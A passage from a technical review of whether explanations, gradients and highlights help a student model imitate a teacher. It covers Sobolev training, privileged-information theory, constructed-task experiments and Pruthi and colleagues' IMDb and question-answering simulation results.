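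Milli and colleagues dropped most of these conditions in their experiments and trained students on ordinary images to match both the teacher's outputs and its gradients. On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy on gold labels after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same kind of network needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

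Those students had the same architecture as their teachers. When a two-layer student copied a one-layer teacher on MNIST, gradients still cut the number of queries by a factor of 100, but when a one-layer student copied a two-layer teacher, the factor was initially 10. Gradients also cut queries by a factor of 10 when VGG11 copied ResNet-18, but hardly helped when ResNet-18 copied VGG11.

Training a network on derivatives as well as values is called Sobolev training, after Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*. Its simplest loss is

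$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(f_S(x_i) - f_T(x_i)\big)^2 + \big\|\nabla_x f_S(x_i) - \nabla_x f_T(x_i)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The derivatives rule out functions that pass through the right points at the wrong slope. For example, a cubic curve has four coefficients, so to identify it a student needs its value at four points, or its value and slope at two. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that true derivatives never increase the number of points needed to identify a function within a family, and reduce it for some families.

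In the experiments, matching gradients greatly reduced the test error on six of seven standard mathematical functions. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With few training points, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the surface nearby, and matching it made the student worse. The method also helped small networks imitate larger ones that play Atari games. The students chose the teacher's preferred action more often on new episodes, although the difference was small for Pong.

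Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, show why a gradient can replace so many labels. (The Jacobian is the table of gradients for all the outputs.) Add random noise $\xi$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to a one-dimensional input. Where both networks are linear, the difference between them at the noisy input is $(f_T - f_S) + \xi(f_T' - f_S')$. After squaring and averaging over the noise, the cross term vanishes and leaves

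$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f_T(x+\xi) - f_S(x+\xi))^2\big] = (f_T - f_S)^2 + \sigma^2 (f_T' - f_S')^2.$$

Matching the gradient at one input therefore has the same effect as matching the teacher's outputs at many nearby inputs. An experimenter who can easily query the teacher could get much of the benefit by having it label more inputs. The equivalence is less useful for text, because a slightly shifted word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, and the student will never receive such inputs.

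The Jacobian has one entry for each pair of input and output, so a teacher's and a student's Jacobians can be compared even when their architectures differ. The gradients may still not help, as with the ResNet-18 student.

### Explanations that rule out students

A highlight contains much less than a gradient, but it can still exclude some students. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a condition on the student, such as "the gradient on this feature must be larger than on that one". The student's class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all functions that training could produce, then shrinks to a subset $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ that meets the condition to within a tolerance $\tau$. If there are enough explained inputs to pin down this subset, the bound on the student's error is roughly

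$$\text{err}(f_S) \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{H}_\tau} \text{err}(f) \;+\; 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_\tau) \;+\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels on $n$ inputs. The explanation lowers the second term because a smaller class has less freedom to fit noise. However, it can raise the first term if it excludes the best function. The explained inputs don't need labels.

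For linear models with weights of length at most $B$ and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Pukdee and colleagues bound the saving. Suppose the explanation fixes the direction of the weights to within an angle $\tau$. The usual complexity bound $B/\sqrt{n}$ is then multiplied by

$$p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad p = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With 100 features and an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the factor is 0.21. Since complexity is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the student reaches the same complexity with about 1/22 of the labels.

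The result for two-layer networks has a stricter condition. If a network has $m$ hidden units with total output weight at most $B$, the bound improves only when $\tau < 2B/3m$. This requires the student's gradient to match the reference almost everywhere, to within two thirds of the average weight of a single unit. Highlights on a few thousand reviews are far from meeting this requirement.

Rough explanations can still help in practice. Pukdee and colleagues classified YouTube comments and Yelp reviews using gradients from a simple rule as explanations, such as a rule that looks for the word "delicious". Their method, which also used unlabelled texts, beat the alternatives at most training-set sizes. One alternative was a plain explanation penalty like those in the previous section, so part of the improvement came from the training method rather than the explanations.

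### Learning with privileged information

An older theory covers any information that is available only during training, which Vapnik and Vashist (2009) called privileged information in *A new learning paradigm*. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a student that learns to classify biopsy images and receives the pathologist's written report on each training image. The data are triplets $(x_i, x_i^*, y_i)$, where $x_i^*$ is the report. Highlights also count as privileged information.

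The theory's main claim is about the speed of learning. Let $h$ now stand for the VC dimension of the student's class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If some function in the class fits all $n$ training examples without error, the bound on the error falls roughly as $h/n$. Otherwise, the part of the bound that depends on $n$ falls as $\sqrt{h/n}$. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference with a case where learning needs 320 examples at the fast rate and 100,000 at the slow one.

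They explain the gap with support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. When the classes overlap, the machine also has to estimate a slack for every training example, the amount by which it misses the margin. If an oracle supplied the slacks of the best available function, the student would learn at the fast rate even when the classes overlap.

No real teacher knows the slacks, so the student learns to predict them from $x^*$, using a second class of functions with VC dimension $h^*$. One part of the resulting bound falls as $(h + h^*)/n$, but another depends on how fast the student learns the slack function, and in standard cases that rate is again slow. Vapnik and Izmailov only guess that a good enough teacher would choose information that makes the rate fast.

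This argument has limited force for a student that imitates a model. A teacher network always gives the same label for the same input, so if the student's function class contains the teacher, some function in that class fits the training labels perfectly and the fast rate applies even without explanations. Privileged information could speed up learning in this way only if the student cannot represent the teacher. It would then show which examples the student should not try to fit, but highlights are not meant to provide that information.

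Later work has also weakened the guarantees. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, gave conditions for fast learning with a more general algorithm, Privileged ERM. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in that analysis. It assumed that combining the student's class of functions with the class of functions on the privileged information gives a class whose VC dimension is the sum of the two, but they constructed two classes of dimension $d$ whose combination has dimension $3d$. They also proved that the algorithm has no better worst-case guarantee than ordinary training unless the class on the privileged information is about as simple as the student's class, or simpler.

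Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, connected this theory to distillation. Their teacher learns from $x^*$, and the student learns from $x$ and the teacher's soft probabilities. They assume that the student alone would learn at the slow rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, that the teacher learns at the fast rate $1/n$, and that the student learns from the teacher at a rate $1/n^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. With $C_S$ and $C_T$ for the complexities of the two classes, the teacher helps if

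$$O\!\left(\frac{C_S + C_T}{n^{\alpha}}\right) + \varepsilon_l + \varepsilon_T \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{C_S}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \varepsilon_S.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the errors that the student and teacher would still make with unlimited data, and $\varepsilon_l$ is the student's permanent error in copying the teacher. The inequality is more likely to hold when the teacher is simple and the student can copy it well. But it depends on $\alpha$ being larger than ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe this is common because soft labels carry more information than hard ones, but they do not prove it.

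Later work has been more sceptical. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that improvements in earlier studies may have had other causes. In their experiments, leading methods failed to transfer the privileged information. *PG-SFT* (2026) cites several recent findings that more or stronger privileged information does not always produce a better student.

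Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, separate two quantities that earlier theory had combined. The potential of privileged information is the difference in error between a model that never has it and one that has it even at test time. Its realisation is the part of that difference that remains when the model has the information in training but not at test time. They estimate the potential from training data alone, by checking whether the better fit the information allows outweighs the complexity it adds. In two kinds of synthetic problem, the estimate tracked the real improvement at test time.

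A large potential does not guarantee that the student improves. The leaking highlights described earlier would have the largest possible potential, but their realisation is zero or negative, since training on them made Pruthi and colleagues' BERT student less accurate.

### From the theorems to real highlights

Most of the favourable results assume exact gradients, and a wrong explanation can do damage that goes unnoticed during training. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that no smooth function can closely match both the teacher's values and a false set of derivatives over the whole input space. But at a finite set of training points, some network can match any values and derivatives perfectly. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training a wide enough two-layer network finds such a fit if the inputs are far enough apart.

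A low explanation loss is no evidence that the explanations were right, because a flexible student can fit wrong ones. If a teacher's output rises in a straight line but the explanations give its slope as zero at every training point, the student can match both the outputs and the explanations by learning a staircase function with a flat step at each point. Both losses are then zero, yet the student is wrong almost everywhere between the points.

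Even an accurate attribution loses most of its content when it becomes a highlight. For a review of 200 tokens, a gradient-based attribution gives 200 signed numbers, while a highlight of the top 20 tokens can carry at most $\log_2 \binom{200}{20} \approx 90$ bits. That is still far more than the single bit in the label, but a highlight of 20 random tokens has just as many bits and gives no information about the teacher.

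Highlights leave out the signs and sizes of the teacher's weights, which the student needs to predict the teacher's output. If a linear teacher gives "superb" a weight of +2 and "dull" a weight of −3, it will classify a review that mentions "superb photography and a dull script" as negative. The highlight shows that both words count, but the student has to learn from labels whether each word's weight is positive or negative and which word counts more. The proof that one gradient reveals every weight therefore does not apply to highlights.

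The 10% cutoff also adds errors. If the teacher uses only five of the 200 tokens, 15 of the 20 marks are spurious. If it uses 40, half of the relevant tokens are unmarked, and attention regularisation will push the student away from them. Spurious marks may average out over many reviews if they fall on different words each time, but they won't if the method is consistently biased towards, say, the start of a text.

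A highlight can also be correct and still useless to a particular student. "Funny, not dull" and "dull, not funny" contain the same words. A teacher that reads word order will label them differently and could properly highlight all three words in both. A student that only counts words must give both reviews the same label, with or without highlights. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) makes this condition explicit. Its theorem on when privileged information lowers error assumes that the student's class can reproduce the predictions of every useful teacher from the ordinary input. (The next section describes tests with known rules, where experimenters can control most of these conditions.)

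### Why the benefit should shrink as labels accumulate

With enough labels, a student gets most of the information that the explanation would have provided. In the counting example, highlights reduce the number of labels needed by dozens, but a student with 10,000 labelled reviews has probably learned the list without them.

In the bound of Pukdee and colleagues, a slightly wrong explanation can help when there are few labels and hurt when there are many. In the linear case above, with $B = 1$ and the factor of 0.21, the explanation lowers the complexity term from 0.20 to 0.04 with 100 labels, and from 0.02 to 0.004 with 10,000. Suppose the best function that satisfies the explanation has an error 0.03 higher than the best function overall. This extra error is the same at every $n$, so the explanation improves the bound up to about 2,750 labels and worsens it after that. These are upper bounds,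 not predictions of actual error, but they suggest lowering the weight $\lambda$ on the explanation loss as the dataset grows.

The decline may not begin with the first example, since multitask learning seems to need a fair number of highlights before it helps at all. A later section gives the gains measured for text models at different dataset sizes.

More labels will not replace an explanation if they leave the same ambiguity. The annotation of Ross and colleagues shows whether a network trained on Decoy MNIST should use the digit or the grey square, which a million more training images would not show.

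## Constructed tasks in which the correct rule is known

With real text, nobody knows exactly which rule a teacher follows, so if explanations bring no gain, the cause may be the explanations, the student or the training method. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a task. They choose the rule, write explanations that state it correctly, and change one condition at a time.

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) reports the most thorough experiments of this type. Each input is a row of 20 whole numbers that the student has to label 1 or 0. The student is RoBERTa, a language model that closely resembles BERT. One row begins with 962 and 1, followed in mixed order by seven 17s, two 27s, two 80s, one 40 and six numbers that don't affect the label.

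The label depends on which of two numbers occurs more often in the row. The first number in the row, the index, stands for a hidden list of four numbers. For 962, the list is 80, 40, 17, 27. The second number, the indicator, selects the first half of the list if it is 1 and the second half if it is 2. Here it is 1, so the label is 1 if the row has more 80s than 40s, which it does (two 80s and one 40). The 17s and 27s don't affect the label. Comparing them would give the same label in this row (seven 17s and two 27s), but across the dataset the two comparisons agree only half the time.

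The explanation for this row is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). It contains the hidden list but not the label, which the student still has to work out by counting. The standard training set has 5,000 rows, ten for each of 500 indices. Rows with the same index have the same explanation.

In principle, a student could learn this task without explanations. The four hidden numbers recur in all ten rows with the same index, so a careful solver could spot them, and ten labels can supply the $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits needed to work out their order. Without explanations, however, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 62.2%, where guessing gives 50%. With 50,000 rows it reached 87.1%. When the 5,000 rows had only a few indices between them, RoBERTa did as well without the hidden lists as with them. Explanations therefore help most when each hidden list comes with few examples.

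### Ways to supply the explanation

Hase and Bansal distinguish three roles for explanations. An explanation can be a target, which the student learns to output along with the label, as in multitask learning. It can be a prior, which steers training towards some weights, as attention regularisation and gradient penalties do. Or it can be an input, which the student receives along with the row. The same information can often play more than one role. In a regression with a single weight, for instance, a teacher can move the student's estimate to any value by adding one example with a suitable label or by changing the student's prior.

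The experiments used a form of input called retrieval, in which the student looks up explanations from the training set. One reason for this choice was that earlier studies had used written explanations as targets without improving accuracy. Another was that giving the student a new input's own explanation at test time requires someone to write it, and the explanation may leak the label.

The retriever is a network $g$ that turns rows and explanations into vectors. It groups the best matches into sets and gives each set $E$ a weight

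$$p(E \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{e \in E} g(e)\cdot g(x)\Big).$$

In the main experiment, RoBERTa makes six predictions for each row, each time reading the row followed by a different set of six explanations. The final prediction is the average of these six, weighted by $p(E \mid x)$. The classification loss trains both networks. During training, the retriever cannot return a row's own explanation.

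Unlike the students in the earlier sections, this one reads explanations at test time. The test row has no explanation of its own, but any training row with the same index has the explanation that the test row would have had. The results therefore show how well a student can use explanations available at test time, and are only weak evidence about a student that sees them only in training.

### What the gain depended on

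| Explanations | Retriever | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | about 62% |
| None, with ten times as many rows | None | 87.1% |
| Full list | Trained | 98.6% |
| Full list, but no index in the rows | Trained | 54.7% |
| Each number shifted at random by up to 2 | Perfect | about 92% |
| List split between two explanations | Perfect | above 98% |
| Only the two numbers to count | Perfect | about 75% |

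Adding explanations for 5,000 rows helped more than adding 45,000 rows without explanations. But retrieval failed when the rows had no index, because the retriever had no simple way to match a row with its explanation. Splitting each explanation's list into parts did no harm with a perfect retriever, so RoBERTa could combine partial explanations. A trained retriever did 6 to 8 points worse on the split lists.

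The 75% in the last row is surprising, since those explanations contain only the two numbers that matter. A student can reach 75% by predicting 1 whenever either comparison favours 1. This is always right when the two comparisons agree and right half the time when they differ. RoBERTa had apparently not learned that the two extra numbers at the end of the row indicated what to count. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would. In another test, they added 5 to every number in the full explanations. RoBERTa had trouble with these when given few examples but learned to interpret them when given more.

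When the two comparisons always agreed in the training data, the student did not need the indicator during training, and the full list stopped helping it choose between them. Accuracy was then no higher than about 75% on test rows, where the comparisons agree only half the time.

Hase and Bansal also tested indices that never occurred in training. In one version, similar indices had similar lists, so an explanation for a nearby index gave a rough idea of the right numbers. Retrieval improved accuracy by 7.6 points. In the other version, they paired indices and lists at random, so a nearby index gave no clue to the new list, but accuracy still rose by 4.3 points. The similarity between lists therefore probably accounts for only about three of the 7.6 points.

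Training was also fragile, and it failed when the retriever and the classifier trained together from the start. Hase and Bansal therefore held the retriever fixed for the first few passes through the data. They needed a retriever that already produced good sentence vectors, because a standard RoBERTa did about as badly as a network with random weights.

### No clear gain on real datasets

Hase and Bansal then applied the method to three real datasets. In e-SNLI, the student predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and every training example has an explanation written by a person. In TACRED and SemEval, the student predicts the relation between two marked words in a sentence. TACRED has only 169 explanations for about 68,000 training examples, and SemEval has only 203 for about 7,000.

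Across nine combinations of dataset and training-set size, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points, averaging about +0.3. None of the changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were 0.7 to 2.3 points, so a small gain remains possible. Without explanations, doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.3 points.

They list six preconditions for retrieval to work and suspect that at least one failed on the real datasets, but can't tell which. Three concern retrieval: an easily computed link between inputs and explanations, a good enough retriever before the classifier trains, and a good enough classifier before the retriever trains. The other three matter for any student. The explanation must contain information that the student can't easily infer from the input and that is relevant to other inputs, and the student must be able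 to learn what the explanation means.

One e-SNLI example shows how the first of these might fail. The first sentence describes a baby playing with a guitar, and the second is "A blonde baby." The explanation is "Not all babies are blonde," which RoBERTa probably learned during pretraining.

### Agents that predict explanations

Hase and Bansal did not use explanations as targets on their constructed task, but Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) did in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. There is no teacher model, so the reward takes the place of the teacher's answers, and a program that has the rule built in generates the explanations.

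The agent is in a simulated room with four objects and gets a reward for choosing the odd one out. In an episode, one object might be green and the others purple, while every shape and texture occurs twice. The agent has to compare all four objects, because the fourth may share a shape that looks unique among the other three. When the agent encounters an object, the program describes its relevant properties. After the agent chooses, the program explains why the choice was right or wrong.

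A small text generator, connected to the same memory that controls the agent's actions, learns to predict these explanations. This is multitask learning. The agent never receives the explanations as input, so it doesn't need them at test time.

| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Three-dimensional room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Finding the relevant property, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
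| Finding the relevant property, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

In the last two tasks, only one property earns a reward in each episode, and the agent has to find out which. It has three practice trials in which it can change an object's colour, shape or texture, followed by a fourth trial worth ten times as much. Only the agents that had learned to predict explanations used the practice trials successfully.

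The gains from explanations depended on how hard the relevant properties were to learn. In the two-dimensional room, agents without explanations learned to use position and, in part, colour, but hardly learned shape or texture. Explanations did not help when only position and colour ever mattered. When only shape and texture mattered, agents made some progress without explanations but learned considerably faster with them.

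*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) also found that explanations were important for learning odd-one-out tasks. In its experiments with language models, including either explanations or step-by-step reasoning in the prompt substantially improved average performance on these tasks, and including both made the improvement more reliable.

### Choosing between rules that both fit

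In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made the training data ambiguous. The correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any one of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which property it had learned.

Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55.4% of the time, by shape 24.2% and by texture 15.4%. When explanations mentioned only one property, agents chose by that property 95.5% of the time for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture. The rewards were the same throughout, so the explanations alone changed which rule the agents learned.

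Hase and Bansal's student could not choose between two rules that always agreed in training, even with the full explanation. Lampinen and colleagues' agents may have done better because they had to predict explanations rather than receive them as inputs. A student can ignore an input, but an agent has to represent texture to predict "uniquely striped". Consistent with this, Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations gave no benefit as inputs, and that adding them as inputs made explanation targets less useful. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

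Marking irrelevant features can also determine which rule a network learns, as it did with the coloured images of Ross and colleagues. But their network needed about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, to switch rules, unless every training batch contained some. With intermediate numbers of annotations or a weaker penalty, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules. A small set of correct explanations may therefore teach a student a mixture of the intended rule and the one it would have learned anyway.

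### Unrelated explanations as a control

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether predicting any structured text helps an agent, whatever the text means. As a control, they used explanations drawn at random from all those that could occur in any room. These brought no benefit in any experiment that included them. A weaker control used explanations that were possible in the current room but did not depend on what the agent was doing. Agents given these learned the basic two-dimensional task much more slowly than agents given the proper explanations, and they did not learn to experiment at all.

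The amount of extra training signal does not explain the benefit either. In the two-dimensional room, agents also learned to reconstruct the images they saw, which gives far more information at every step than a short sentence does. Agents with reconstruction but no explanations did poorly, while agents with explanations but no reconstruction did well.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a similar control on mazes and got a very different result. The teacher is A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. It produces a trace, which lists the squares it considers and their costs. The student is a small language model, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes to write a trace and then the path. For the control, the researchers gave each maze the trace of another maze but kept its own correct path.

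| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Cave-like mazes, new to the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-like mazes, paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Tree-like mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Tree-like mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Mazes with random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Mazes with random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

(The figures are the share of mazes for which the student found a valid path. A random walk carves the cave-like mazes in the last column, and none of the students trained on them.)

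Training on correct traces raised accuracy on tree-like mazes by 70 points over training on paths alone. The swapped traces worked at least as well, even though none of the traces that those students wrote was valid for its maze. The gain from correct traces is therefore not strong evidence that the student had learned to search.

Mixing the two kinds of trace lowered accuracy in a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when a few of the traces were swapped and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness.

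This does not contradict the agents' results, because the maze student also writes a trace at test time. The extra steps before the answer may help it even when their content is wrong. Lampinen and colleagues' agents gain nothing of this sort, since they can act without producing a sentence. Swapped traces also aren't pure noise. They have the correct format and describe legal searches of similar mazes. A student trained on answers alone is therefore not enough of a comparison for crediting a gain to what an explanation says. (The next section covers random and trivial highlights on real text.)

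### From written rules to real attributions

These experiments show that some combinations of conditions are enough for a large gain. For example, the agents learned from explanations that were accurate, specific to the situation and tied to a property they would otherwise have missed. But the explanations all came from programs that already had the rule or carried out the algorithm, not from an attribution method applied to a trained network.

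In Hase and Bansal's example row, a highlight could leave out much of the information needed to apply the rule. A complete highlight would mark the index, the indicator, both 80s and the 40, which are five of the row's 20 numbers. A highlight of the top 10% would mark only two. Even the complete highlight would not show which of the two numbers being compared has to be more frequent for the label to be 1. If the teacher had learned the rule imperfectly, a faithful attribution would differ from the highlight that the true rule implies.

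Errors in real attributions may also be harder to overcome than Hase and Bansal's random shifts. Those shifts average out to zero, so a student that combines several noisy explanations gets closer to the true list. Combining explanations would not remove the consistent biases described earlier.

A large gain on a constructed task may not carry over to real data. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained language models on questions about fictional worlds, with rule-generated solutions. Supervised training on the solution traces improved scores on the constructed task but not on real benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on rule-generated data did improve scores on real benchmarks.

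## Text models imitating a text model

When the teacher is a trained network, nobody can check its explanations against a known rule, but an experimenter can still measure whether the explanations help a student. Pruthi and colleagues did this in 2020, and several later studies build on their experiments.

The teacher was BERT-base, the smaller of two standard versions of BERT, trained to label IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled 93.5% of its test reviews correctly. The students' training and test reviews all came from this test set, which the teacher had not trained on. The teacher would probably have made few mistakes for the students to copy on reviews it had trained on.

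Pruthi and colleagues ran the seven attribution methods described earlier on each training review and kept each method's top 10% of tokens. They also trained students with no highlights, with a random 10% of tokens highlighted, and with the leaking highlights (the first tenth of a positive review, the second tenth of a negative one).

The four students were BERT-base, the larger BERT-large, a plain BiLSTM and a BiLSTM with an attention layer. Attention regularisation used 1,000 or 2,000 reviews and multitask learning used 4,000 or 8,000, so the results don't compare the two training methods on equal amounts of data. The plain BiLSTM used only multitask learning, which leaves 14 combinations of student, method and dataset size. The table gives simulation accuracy for six of them.

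| Highlights | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 | 2,000 | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | 8,000 | Plain BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Leaking | 82.8 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
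| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 93.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

For the BERT-base student, attention highlights were best in every column and integrated gradients came second. With 1,000 reviews, attention highlights reduced disagreements with the teacher from 85 to 61 per 1,000 test reviews. LIME and the two simplest gradient methods made almost no difference at that size.

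These gains look larger when expressed as savings in training data. BERT-base did slightly better with 1,000 reviews and attention highlights (93.9%) than with 4,000 reviews and no highlights (93.6%). It also did better with 2,000 highlighted reviews than with 8,000 plain ones. Highlights from integrated gradients cut the number of reviews needed by about half. But if unlabelled reviews are plentiful and the teacher takes little compute to run, collecting the extra labels may be just as easy.

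The scores also allow a rough check on whether the student learned about this teacher or only about film reviews. With 8,000 reviews and attention highlights, the student disagreed with the teacher on 3.4% of test reviews. If the teacher was wrong on 6.5% of them, the student must have repeated at least nearly half of its mistakes. Without highlights, the student disagreed on 5.1%, so it must have repeated at least a fifth. These figures do not show how much of the gain was specific to the teacher, because both are minimums and two models can misread the same sarcastic review independently.

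### Gains from highlights without useful content

In sentiment analysis, the largest gain from attention highlights was seven points, for the plain BiLSTM trained on 4,000 reviews. Layer conductance and integrated gradients helped this student even more. However, random highlights raised the same student's score by 4.7 points, so about two thirds of the gain from attention highlights required no information about which words the teacher used. Leaking highlights raised the score by 6.3 points.

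Pruthi and colleagues expected multitask learning to bring no benefit when the highlights are uninformative. They also write that leaking highlights never beat training without highlights, which this column contradicts. They mark DeepLIFT's gain as statistically significant but not the larger gains from random and leaking highlights, so the missing marks are only weak evidence that those larger gains are noise.

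A likely cause is that the plain BiLSTM had barely learned the task. Its score without highlights rose from 71.1% to 85.1% when the data doubled, and the BiLSTM with an attention layer already reached 85.8% with 4,000 reviews. A network training this badly may improve with any second loss that stabilises its training. Highlights that leak the label may help further, because the labeller must predict the review's label to know which tenth of the review to mark. The labelling task then repeats the teacher's answer at many positions in the text.

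The other students gained little or nothing from random highlights. In multitask learning, the BiLSTM with an attention layer scored 86.0% with random highlights and 85.8% without them at 4,000 reviews, and 88.5% either way at 8,000. For the two BERT students, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.6 points. A second task therefore does not help every student, but because it helped the plain BiLSTM, a gain can be credited to the content of the highlights only after a comparison with random ones. The next table gives that comparison, with the published scores averaged over all 14 combinations.

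| Highlights | Average gain over none | Average gain over random | Combinations with a higher score than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.5 | 2.1 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Layer conductance | 1.8 | 1.4 | 13 |
| LIME | 1.0 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Gradient norm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |

Attention highlights still beat random highlights by about two points. For the plain BiLSTM, the advantage was 2.3 points with 4,000 reviews and 1.9 with 8,000, similar to the other students. The four weakest methods beat random highlights by only about half a point on average. All 14 combinations share one teacher and one dataset, so they are not independent confirmations.

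In attention regularisation, uninformative highlights never brought a clear gain, and leaking ones sharply lowered some models' scores. The BiLSTM with an attention layer lost about ten points at both dataset sizes, and BERT-base lost slightly less than that with 1,000 reviews. BERT-large lost only 2.3 points with 1,000 reviews and 0.3 with 2,000.

The loss may explain why random highlights are so much less harmful than leaking ones. A student that cannot predict where the highlights will fall minimises the average KL penalty by matching the average of the targets. This average is spread evenly over the whole review for random highlights, but only over the first fifth for leaking ones. Training on leaking highlights therefore pushes the student to ignore the other four fifths, including any verdict at the end.

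*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) uses finer controls of the same type. It fine-tunes language models to score conversations and replaces the words of the written explanations in several ways. Real explanations worked best throughout. Random dictionary words did about as well as no explanation, or slightly worse, on several datasets. But words drawn at random from the real explanations beat training without explanations, and drawing them from explanations of the same score worked better still. Words from explanations can therefore convey something about the task or the label even when they are jumbled and give no reason. Random highlights of film reviews are more like the dictionary words, since their positions are unrelated to the label.

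### Why attention highlights did best

Attention highlights may have an unfair advantage in the ranking. Attention regularisation trains the student's attention, so targets taken from the teacher's attention may suit it better than targets from LIME or gradients. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention highlights also did well in multitask learning, even for the plain BiLSTM, which has no attention.

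The reply is only partly convincing. The plain BiLSTM benefited from attention highlights, but with 4,000 reviews it benefited more from layer conductance and integrated gradients, and leaking highlights came within 0.7 points. With 8,000 reviews, attention highlights were best by 0.9 points.

Their scores are better evidence that attention highlights did not win only because the loss acts on attention. Under attention regularisation, the BiLSTM with an attention layer did better with layer conductance highlights than with attention highlights, scoring 81.7% against 81.1% with 1,000 reviews and 85.5% against 84.6% with 2,000. If the loss alone explained the win, attention highlights should have won here too.

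But attention highlights may have a different advantage, because their lead depends on how closely the student resembles the teacher. For BERT-base, which has the same architecture as the teacher, they beat the next-best method by about 1.5 points on average. For BERT-large the lead was 0.7 points, and for each BiLSTM they averaged slightly below the best alternative. The lead for BERT students also held in multitask learning, where no loss acts directly on the attention weights. Another BERT's attention may be easy for a BERT student to predict.

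If attention highlights help a student, this may be partly because they are easy to learn, and not only because they describe the teacher accurately. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* gives some support to this idea. It trains a separate transformer to reproduce the attribution maps of a translation model. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce, and the easier a method's maps were to reproduce, the more they helped the student. The evidence is indirect because that student also receives the maps at test time.

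### Question answering and the effect of more data

Pruthi and colleagues also tested question answering, with a teacher based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT. The teacher outputs an answer together with links between phrases in the question and the passage. The student was BERT, and its score is the F1 overlap between the words of its answers and the teacher's. Pruthi and colleagues report these scores:

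| Training examples | No explanations | Attention regularisation | Attention alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
| 1,000 | 37.7 | 42.8 | 46.9 |
| 4,000 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| 16,000 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

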